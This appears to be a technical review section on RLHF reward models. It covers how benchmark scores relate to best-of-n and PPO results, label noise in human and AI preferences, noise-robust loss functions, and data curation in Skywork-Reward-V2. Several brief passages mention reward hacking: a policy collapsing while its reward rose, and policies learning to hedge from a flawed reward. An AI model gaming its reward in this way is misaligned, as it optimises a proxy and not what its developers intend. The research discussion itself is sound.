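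Errors on high-scoring responses are the dangerous ones because optimization favors those responses. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a small average error under the starting policy therefore does not guarantee a good final policy.

### What benchmark scores predict

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, measures accuracy on pairs of responses covering chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version.

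Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it performs in best-of-n sampling. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, on seven standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. This fits the theory, since best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

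The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, then measured its average score on nine tests. The model's average before this training was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
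| Tulu base, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, other training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Eight of the nine reward models in the first row scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, and their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. The best PPO result came from the lowest-scoring of the eight. The ninth model scored 49.8 on the benchmark, and its PPO result was 60.2. The benchmark identified the models trained on flipped labels, one of which made the policy much worse than it was at the start. A very low score is therefore a useful warning, but score differences among decent models did not predict PPO results. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which may hide differences in how soon the policies got worse.

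Of the 17 reward models, the Llama-based ones had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-n results, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues call these models off-policy because they come from a different model lineage than the policy. This use of the term is broader than applying it only to responses that were not sampled from the policy. The mismatch was not large, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model. Reward models with a Tulu base but different training prompts also did worse than the matched ones, but by a smaller margin. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

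The cause is still unknown. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, but they did not show that this explains the PPO results. In the best-of-n tests, the Llama-based models did well at ranking responses from the same policy that PPO started with. Their weakness must therefore lie in something best-of-n does not test, such as small gaps between likely responses or errors on the new responses that appear during training.

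### Benchmarks that disagree

Malik and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between RewardBench 2 and other benchmarks, and among those others, over the same 17 reward models. These correlations are inflated because the set included models trained on flipped labels, which any sensible benchmark would rank last. Among good models the agreement is much weaker. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a report on a family of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open models. As scores on the first RewardBench rose from about 80 to over 90, results on newer benchmarks sometimes improved, fell or stayed the same. For example, InternLM2-20B and ArmoRM both scored about 90 on the first RewardBench, but 56.3 and 66.5 on the second. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so part of the progress on the leaderboard came from variations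 on the same approach.

The most direct check uses human votes on the finished policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model with several reward models and put the results on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in these votes. The paper's own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, which a program can mark as right or wrong. Besides accuracy, it measures how the quality of the response a reward model selects changes as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. On a coding test, many reward models picked worse answers as candidates were added, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

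Later work has found the same gap between accuracy and usefulness in other settings. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA reasoning models, a reward model with a higher RewardBench score does not necessarily produce a better chat model, and its vulnerability to hacking matters more. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models had similar benchmark accuracy, but the policy trained with one kept improving while the policy trained with the other collapsed even as its reward rose.

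A benchmark closer to the intended task may better predict how useful a reward model is, though the evidence is thin. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models recognize what a particular user wants. They compared the ranking of six reward models on the benchmark with the rankings of the outputs obtained using those models. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, versus 0.14 or less for two older personalized benchmarks. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but with only six models a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

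### Does coarser scoring contradict the case for variance?

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that many gaps between scores are harmful because they separate equally good answers, whereas the argument for variance suggests that wide gaps are good. In their example, the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. A popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, −1.3 and Hsieh Su-wei, a women's doubles champion, −8.2. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3, slightly less than a player who won nothing that year. A policy can learn preferences from such gaps that have nothing to do with answering correctly.

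Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better response scores higher than a worse one by more than a chosen tolerance. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within that tolerance of each other. On the part of RewardBench 2 with several correct answers per question, four well-known reward models had a discriminative ability of 93% to 99% but a specificity of only 35% to 45%.

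Their remedy is to group responses whose scores are too close to distinguish and give each group a whole-number rank. To judge which scores are too close, the method runs the reward model four times on each response, switching off a random 2% of its units each time, and uses the spread of the scores to estimate their uncertainty. The method made training about 15% slower.

Total reward variance, the quantity in the theorem, is the variance between the average scores of different quality levels plus the average variance within each level. Suppose two equally good responses score 3 and 1, two equally bad ones score −1 and −3, and all four are equally likely. The total variance is 5, of which 4 comes from the difference in quality and 1 from differences within the levels. Perfect grouping would remove only the variance within the levels. The theorem shows that low total variance makes training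 slow, not that every kind of variance improves the policy. The two positions are therefore compatible in principle, and the high-variance but inaccurate model in Razin and colleagues' second experiment supports both.

In practice, grouping involves a trade-off because nobody knows the true quality levels and responses are sometimes grouped incorrectly. For the reward model GRM, grouping raised specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. If every response to a prompt lands in the same group, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping may slow learning.

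They first tested the method by deliberately adding a flaw to the training data. They trained reward models mostly on pairs in which one response followed instructions correctly, but 10% or 20% of the pairs rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw scores learned to hedge, and their correctness eventually declined. Training on grouped scores largely prevented this.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, and evaluated it on three tests, which gave 24 comparisons. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 and made no significant difference in the other 14. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with only three runs per setting. In one of the 14, the average on a mathematics test fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because a single run failed. Several of the large gains also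 came from avoiding damage caused by training. With GRM and a weak KL penalty, grouping raised the mathematics score from 39.5 to 45.9, but the model had scored 47.2 before training. All runs used GRPO, which normalizes the rewards, so they don't show how grouping would affect training speed under a method without normalization.

### What to measure before using a reward model

The right checks depend on how the reward model will be used. For best-of-n sampling, a developer can reasonably use a benchmark such as RewardBench 2 to shortlist candidates. The developer should then measure each candidate's accuracy on responses from the model that will generate the answers, and plot the quality of the selected response against n to see whether quality starts to fall as n grows. About 400 labeled pairs are enough to estimate an accuracy of 70% to within about 4.5 percentage points, which can rule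 out a poor candidate but not separate two similar ones.

For reinforcement learning, developers should also measure reward variance, which is how widely a reward model spreads its scores across responses to the same prompt. They can do this without labels by sampling perhaps 16 responses to each of several hundred training prompts, putting the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale, and comparing their spread. Prompts whose responses all get similar scores will contribute little to training. A smaller labeled sample should include pairs of responses that people judge equally good, because these are needed to measure how much of the spread is spurious.

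None of these checks covers the responses that the policy will learn to produce. To test those, the developer needs to do a short training run with each remaining candidate, collect fresh human judgments or run verifiable tests at several points, and track side effects such as longer responses. If the best candidate comes from another model lineage, Malik and colleagues advise copying its training recipe instead of the finished model. The developer would then use the same data and settings to train a new reward model from the policy's own supervised fine-tuned model, and include it in the trial.

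## Mislabeled preferences and losses that allow for them

Every check described so far compares a reward model with preference labels, and many of those labels are wrong. Some pairs are too close in quality to rank reliably, some labelers are careless, some disagree about what makes a response good, and AI judges also make errors.

### Where wrong labels come from

Near ties cause much of the noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project on summarizing Reddit posts, the researchers labeled some pairs themselves. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which compared two summaries from the same policy, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which compared a model's summary with a human-written one. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time, so many of the disagreements were probably oversights that a second look could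 fix.

Labelers' error rate can be estimated from how often they agree. If every pair has a right answer and two labelers each choose wrongly with probability ε, independently of each other, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Under these assumptions, the 73% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues measured among their training labelers implies that each was wrong about 16% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 13%. This estimate leaves out errors that labelers share, such as a tendency to prefer confident falsehoods.

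The same person's ratings can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores people gave on a 100-point scale when they rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, ratings for equivalent prompts with different wording were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases.

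Such errors don't necessarily average out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether excluding these raters produces a better reward model.

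AI judges are not clearly better or worse than people at labeling preferences. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates, meaning how often labels disagree with a reference such as expert judgment. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the rates were 19% to 37% for people and 15% to 34% for AI judges.

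### Errors and real disagreement

In these rates, a labeler with unusual taste counts as wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several labels per pair. Labelers preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone was nearly indifferent. The researchers read a sample of these disagreements to find the causes, which could overlap. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while mistakes in a response, which a labeler might overlook, played a part in only 14% and 24%. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response took 356 words and the other 53, and a labeler could prefer either without making an error.

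Reward models' preference probabilities barely reflect such splits. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on MultiPref, the average probability it gave its favored response was 0.84 on pairs where labelers agreed on a winner and 0.76 on pairs that most labelers had called a tie.

Experts disagree in this way too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats only logical contradictions in the labels as errors and removes them. It keeps differences of degree, such as when one labeler rates the losing response "normal" and another rates it "bad".

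Liu and colleagues describe a common statistical remedy that gives each labeler a reliability k and multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model by it. A labeler with k near zero is treated as choosing almost at random. This accounts for carelessness but not for differences in taste, because all labelers with a positive k are still assumed to share one ranking. Asking each labeler the same question more than once can help separate the two, since people who contradict themselves are probably making errors, while people who are consistent but disagree with each other probably differ in taste or read the instructions differently.

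### What uniform flipping does to the reward

The simplest model of label noise ignores these distinctions. Let p be the probability that a careful labeler prefers response A to response B, and suppose that an error then reverses the label with probability ε, whatever the pair. A label in favor of A is either a correct record of a preference for A or a reversed record of a preference for B, so its probability is

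(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, the observed probability is 0.70. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward margin is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so it shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. The ranking of the two responses doesn't change, because the observed probability stays above one half whenever p is above one half and ε is below one half.

Label noise shrinks larger margins more. Even if everyone prefers A, at most 75% of the labels can favor it, which limits the margin to log 3, or 1.10. This makes the margins inconsistent across pairs. If A is 2.20 better than B and B is 2.20 better than C, then A is 4.39 better than C, but the noisy labels imply margins of 0.85, 0.85 and 1.07. An ordinary reward model can only approximate these, because it gives each response a single reward and the first two margins must therefore add up to the third.

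Shrinking the reward margins between responses doesn't change which one best-of-n sampling selects, as long as their order is still right. In reinforcement learning, though, shrinking a margin from 2.20 to 0.85 has the same effect on the optimal policy's relative probabilities for the two responses as making the KL penalty 2.6 times as large.

Flipped labels also distort measured accuracy. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly scores only 75% on test labels with 25% flips, because it disagrees with every flipped label. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, a model that ranks a fraction a of pairs correctly scores ε + (1 − 2ε)a, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the flips. With 25% flips, true accuracies of 90% and 80% would appear as 70% and 65%, which makes good reward models hard to tell apart.

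Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how mislabeled preferences affect trained policies. They labeled pairs with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model, corrupted the labels, and used DPO to train 770-million-parameter policies on summarization and dialogue. They then compared each policy with its starting model. Below 30% noise, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained policy still won more than half of the comparisons. A stronger KL penalty did not make training more robust, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the results much worse.

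### Noise that depends on the pair

A labeler may favor whichever response appears first, which makes errors more common in one direction. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that randomizing the order of the responses makes this noise symmetric, so that labels are equally likely to be flipped in either direction. Other ways the error rate can depend on the pair are harder to remove.

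Noise concentrated on near ties is the mildest kind. Researchers usually simulate it by dividing the gold reward margin by a temperature and drawing the label with the resulting Bradley–Terry probability. Dividing every margin by the same number keeps the rewards consistent with each other and in the same order. Aouad and colleagues used this kind of noise in their scaling experiment, with a temperature of 1. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes it as more realistic than uniform flipping. However, Gao, Alon and Metzler found no significant difference between near-tie noise and uniform flips at the same overall rate. One likely reason is that a high rate requires a high temperature, which spreads the errors over nearly all pairs.

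Noise that depends on content can do more damage. Suppose labelers can't follow long technical proofs and mislabel 60% of the pairs. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.6, the better proof is labeled as preferred only 42% of the time, so it appears to be the worse one. Collecting more labels from the same people only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct for this by estimating a separate ε for each pair from the lengths of the responses, their probability under the language model, and the margin between them. If the estimate exceeds one half, training can treat the label as reversed. But a real 42% preference with no errors would explain an observed share of 42% equally well. Only the assumption that such features reveal errors separates the two explanations, and people may also truly differ on long responses.

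### Label smoothing and the unbiased loss

A developer can change the training loss to allow for flips without knowing which labels are wrong. Let Δ be the reward of the response labeled better minus the reward of the other, and let ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) be the usual loss, where σ is the logistic function. Label smoothing replaces ℓ(Δ) with

(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ)

The loss now includes a small penalty for overconfidence in the label. With ε = 0.25, training widens a pair's margin only up to 1.10 and reduces any larger margin. This limits overconfidence but does not undo the noise. If label noise has already lowered the observed probability from 0.90 to 0.70, smoothing applies the same formula again and lowers it to 0.60, which corresponds to a margin of 0.41.

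Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead subtract the second term and rescale:

((1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over possible flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and a flip changes the sign of Δ. In the average, the ℓ(−Δ) terms cancel and the ℓ(Δ) terms sum to ((1 − ε)² − ε²)ℓ(Δ)/(1 − 2ε), which equals ℓ(Δ). For example, with Δ = 1 and ε = 0.25, the loss is −0.19 for a correct label and 1.81 for a flipped one. Their average, weighted by 0.75 and 0.25, is 0.31, which is the ordinary loss for a margin of 1.

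The drawback of this loss is its higher variance. Label flips give it a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ²/(1 − 2ε)², which is 4 times that of the ordinary loss at ε = 0.25 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. For a simplified class of policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), where n is the number of preference pairs. Keeping the same bound at 25% noise therefore requires four times as much data as with noise-free labels.

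The method also needs a value for ε. The proofs assume that the developer knows it, but Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Repeated labels can give a rough estimate, as in the 16% calculation above, but that estimate includes differences in taste as well as labeling errors.

Another difficulty is that the unbiased loss has no lower bound on a finite dataset, because it keeps falling as Δ grows. A reward model flexible enough to memorize its training data can therefore keep lowering the loss by fitting every label, including the wrong ones.

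### The unbiased reward model loss

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that avoids this. Writing a for ε/(1 − ε), it is

−log((exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1))

Apart from a constant, this equals −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)), the ordinary log loss applied to the flipped probability derived earlier. The reward model predicts the clean preference, the formula adds the expected noise, and training compares the result with the noisy label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss for DPO but rejected it because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. But with enough data and the right ε, its minimum is at the correct margin. Xu and colleagues also use it, with a different ε for each pair.

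The losses differ most in how they treat a label that contradicts the reward model. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin toward the label at ε = 0.25.

| Loss | Δ = −3 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Unbiased loss | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

At Δ = −3, the reward model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. The ordinary loss pushes the model hardest towards the label on such pairs, and the unbiased loss pushes even harder. Wang and colleagues' loss has almost no effect on them. This protects against flipped labels on easy pairs, but it makes the model slow to correct confident mistakes.

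Wang and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's HH dialogue data and on TL;DR, a summarization dataset. They used the original labels, which contain natural noise, and versions with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. If 16% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% would leave 43% wrong. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels, they tested only natural noise. For each of 1,000 prompts, each reward model chose the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared that choice with the supervised model's default answer. The table gives win rates in percent.

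| Data and base model | Added flips | Ordinary | Smoothing | Unbiased loss | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, Llama 3B | 0% | 80.0 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| HH, Llama 3B | 40% | 69.7 | 70.1 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| HH, Qwen 1.7B | 0% | 63.4 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| HH, Qwen 1.7B | 40% | 43.9 | 46.2 | 52.1 | 58.2 |
| TL;DR, Llama 3B | 0% | 79.4 | 80.8 | 77.3 | 82.8 |
| TL;DR, Llama 3B | 40% | 69.1 | 69.9 | 68.6 | 77.5 |
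| TL;DR, Qwen 1.7B | 0% | 81.3 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.7B | 40% | 63.3 | 66.4 | 64.7 | 71.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | 0% | 68.9 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 72.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen 8B | 0% | 54.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 64.6 |

With natural noise, the new loss beat the best alternative in all six comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 3.6 points. A win rate from 1,000 prompts has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single gain. With 40% added label flips, the new loss led by 5 to 8 points in three of four cases. With 20%, the unbiased loss narrowly beat it once.

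The new loss also did better in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train policies on the HH data. With the original labels, these policies beat the supervised model 60.3% of the time using the new loss and 55.0% using the ordinary one. With 40% added flips, the figures were 56.5% and 48.5%. The new loss also did best when flips were concentrated on near ties. Wang and colleagues did not test noise that reverses the order, and their theory requires ε to stay below one half for every pair.

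Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the noise does no harm, and they recommend a default of a = 0.8, which corresponds to 44% noise, for a rescaled version of the loss. The proof assumes that every pair has a certain winner, which isn't true when people really disagree. If 60% of people prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, all without error, correcting for 40% noise makes the preference look unanimous: (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.8) = 1. At the recommended setting, training pushes the margin wider without limit on any pair where more than 56% of labels agree. The reward model still ranks the majority's choice higher, but the margin no longer reflects how many people prefer each response.

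### Leaving out labels that don't fit their neighbors

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, use similar examples to identify suspect labels. Their method, SelectiveRM, trains on single responses labeled good or bad instead of on pairs. It relies on optimal transport, a way of matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible.

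A frozen language model converts each prompt and response into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together. The reward model then predicts a score for every example in a batch. The penalty for matching the label of one example with the prediction for another is the squared distance between their vectors plus the loss between that label and that prediction. If a response has the label "bad" but the reward model rates it and its close neighbors as good, every match for that label has a high penalty.

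Ordinary optimal transport would still have to match this label to something. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the total, leaves out the part that matches worst, and updates the reward model on the rest. It repeats the matching during training, so a label left out at one step can be used at another. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the noise rate, which they estimate with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a classifier finds implausible. Its estimates ranged from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, to 39% for HH and 48% for SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences. These estimates depend on how well the classifier can predict the labels, so a high one may partly reflect subjective or difficult judgments.

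In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues converted the ratings in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF into two classes, then added artificial noise by flipping 20% of the training labels. They left the test labels unchanged. The reward model was a small network on top of the frozen vectors. The table compares mean squared error on the test labels for SelectiveRM, ordinary training and the best of 15 other methods for noisy labels.

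| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Existing methods could therefore provide most of the improvement over ordinary training. Leaving out some labels mattered more than comparing texts. On HelpSteer, removing the distance term raised the error from 0.063 to 0.065, while matching every label raised it to 0.067. On UltraFeedback, the error was 0.109 without the distance term and 0.116 when every label was matched.

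Pan and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO on PKU-SafeRLHF and had DeepSeek-V3 judge the policies' answers to harmful requests. With Qwen2.5-7B, replacing ordinary reward training with SelectiveRM raised the share of safe answers from 72.7% to 74.5% on the benchmark HarmBench and from 21.7% to 26.8% on prompts designed to elicit toxic text. With LLaMA2-7B, the gains were 1.2 and 3.6 points. They did not compare SelectiveRM with the pairwise losses above, and the published results cannot be compared because the data format and measures differ.

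SelectiveRM depends on correct labels being more consistent with their neighbors than wrong ones, a limitation that Pan and colleagues acknowledge. If labelers regularly prefer fluent but false answers, the wrong labels are consistent with each other, and the method may leave out the few correct ones.

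## Filtering, relabeling and curating preference pairs

Before training, a developer can look for pairs whose labels are probably wrong, instead of changing the loss. The developer can then delete a suspect pair, give it less weight, flip its label, or ask a person or an AI judge to relabel it. These methods all require a second opinion on each pair and differ mainly in where it comes from.

### Grading the data with reward models

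The approach goes back to *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which used reward models trained on the same data to check the labels. The team trained ten reward models on the preference pairs, shuffled differently for each model. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result over the ten models. This average, which they call the preference strength, is negative when the models on average favor the response the labeler rejected, even though they trained on that pair. About a quarter of the training pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset had a negative preference strength.

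In one of these pairs, a user asked how to study for a test efficiently. The labeler chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the preference strength was −5.86. In another, a user wanted help with a running routine, both responses were clarifying questions, and the preference strength was 0.003.

As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 96% of the pairs in the group with the highest strength, 54% in the group nearest zero, and 16% in the lowest group. They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the bottom 20% did worse than chance on validation pairs, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels in the bottom 20% made those pairs about as useful as ordinary data. These training results are weaker evidence of labeling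 errors than GPT-4's labels, which are more independent. Pairs selected for contradicting the general pattern will teach a model to contradict it, whether they contain mistakes or unusual tastes.

The most complete version of the method replaces each label with a probability, σ(preference strength), so the new reward model learns to reproduce the average of the ten earlier ones. The target for the chosen response is 0.003 in the studying example, which effectively flips the label, and 0.50 in the running example, which pulls the two rewards together. A clear case, such as refusing to reveal a singer's home address, gets a target of 0.9999.

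Wang, Zheng and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B policies with PPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policy trained with these soft labels to one trained with an ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts per test. The new policy won 69 comparisons and lost 7 on harmful prompts, but won 24 and lost 16 on prompts testing helpfulness. Its score on MT-Bench rose from 5.82 to 6.32. Its answers on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, were 14% longer, and because AI judges favor long answers, length may explain part of the improvement.

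### How Skywork-Reward-V2 reduced 40 million pairs to 26 million

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project of Liu, Zeng and colleagues applied filtering on a much larger scale and added human judgment. Their dataset, SynPref-40M, combines 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the pairs, language models wrote the prompts, the responses or both.

The first stage covered just under a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models first described the type of task in each pair, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user would want, and how an annotator should decide. Fewer than 20 human annotators then checked some of the pairs to produce "gold" labels. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgment themselves. If an annotator could not tell which response was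 better, the team discarded the pair.

In each round, the team first trained a reward model on "silver" labels, which came from language models, and tested it on the gold pairs. They then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to the gold pairs the model had trouble with. For each gold pair the model ranked incorrectly, they retrieved eight similar pairs. For each one it ranked correctly, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave the human choice. For example, they retrieved four pairs when p was 0.6 and one when p was 0.9.

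Several language models labeled each retrieved pair repeatedly, using prompts that included up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels as examples. The team combined the models' judgments into silver labels for the next round of training.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. Language models judged only the pairs whose existing label differed from the prediction of the best first-stage reward model, again with gold examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate "gold" reward model only on human-checked labels. As a further check, they kept pairs whose original label matched this gold model's prediction and either the language models' judgment or the best first-stage reward model's prediction. They kept 26 million pairs in total and set aside 14 million.

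The final reward models were trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

### Which steps made the difference

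Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of curation on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data did not improve on the seed model. With curated data, scores kept rising, and about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. A reward model trained on all the existing public datasets combined, without curation, averaged 68.9, compared with 69.4 for the best single dataset.

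The comparison of labeling methods covered only the first round. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, and human curation added 2.3 points over the seed model. Adding similar human-labeled pairs to the language models' prompts improved on plain language-model labeling by 0.9 points.

The gain also depended on how people labeled the pairs. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points. With the descriptions written by language models, the gain was 1.1 points, and with the full protocol, including search and other tools, it was 3.2. The annotators labeled a different subset of pairs under each condition, and reward models trained on these subsets had already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 may therefore be due to chance, but the advantage of the full protocol is too large to be explained that way.

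The difference between human-guided and automatic curation grew over later rounds. The table shows average benchmark scores after the eighth.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, plus flipped pairs | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus flipped pairs | 83.0 |

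The poor result for automatic curation may be out of date. The early judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues could not afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale. They later pooled all the project's judges, including stronger ones, and the pool itself averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks. Judges this strong might need much less human guidance.

The project also compares better data with altered losses. Other teams had modified the loss or architecture of reward models based on Gemma 2 27B. The original Skywork model averaged 71.2, higher than all of these variants, two of which averaged 71.0 and 65.0. By contrast, new data raised the average of Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B reward model from 69.1 to 85.8. Liu, Zeng and colleagues limit their claim about losses to the Gemma series. They did not test the noise-corrected losses discussed earlier, or whether a different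 loss would improve results on the curated data.

### Flipping versus deleting

Flipping a label keeps the pair but can introduce a new error. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and a checking model is also wrong on 20% of pairs, independently of the labels. The two disagree on 32% of pairs, and the original label is right in half of those. Deleting the disputed pairs raises label accuracy from 80% to 94%, because an error survives only if the label and the checker are both wrong. Flipping the disputed labels leaves accuracy at 80%, because every label then matches the checker's.

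If the checker is wrong on only 5% of pairs, 83% of the disputed labels are wrong. Flipping all the disputed labels gives 95% accuracy on the full dataset, while deleting the disputed pairs gives 99% accuracy on the remaining 77%. Flipping therefore makes sense only when the checker is much more reliable than the labels.

The Skywork results fit this. People who checked a random sample from the second stage agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had flipped. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. Adding flipped pairs raised the reward model's score by 2 to 5 points throughout the first stage when humans guided the process, but changed it by less than a point in either direction when they didn't. In the final 8-billion-parameter model, adding flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6.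 Liu, Zeng and colleagues caution that they did not verify this pool rigorously and that some discarded pairs were probably labeled correctly.

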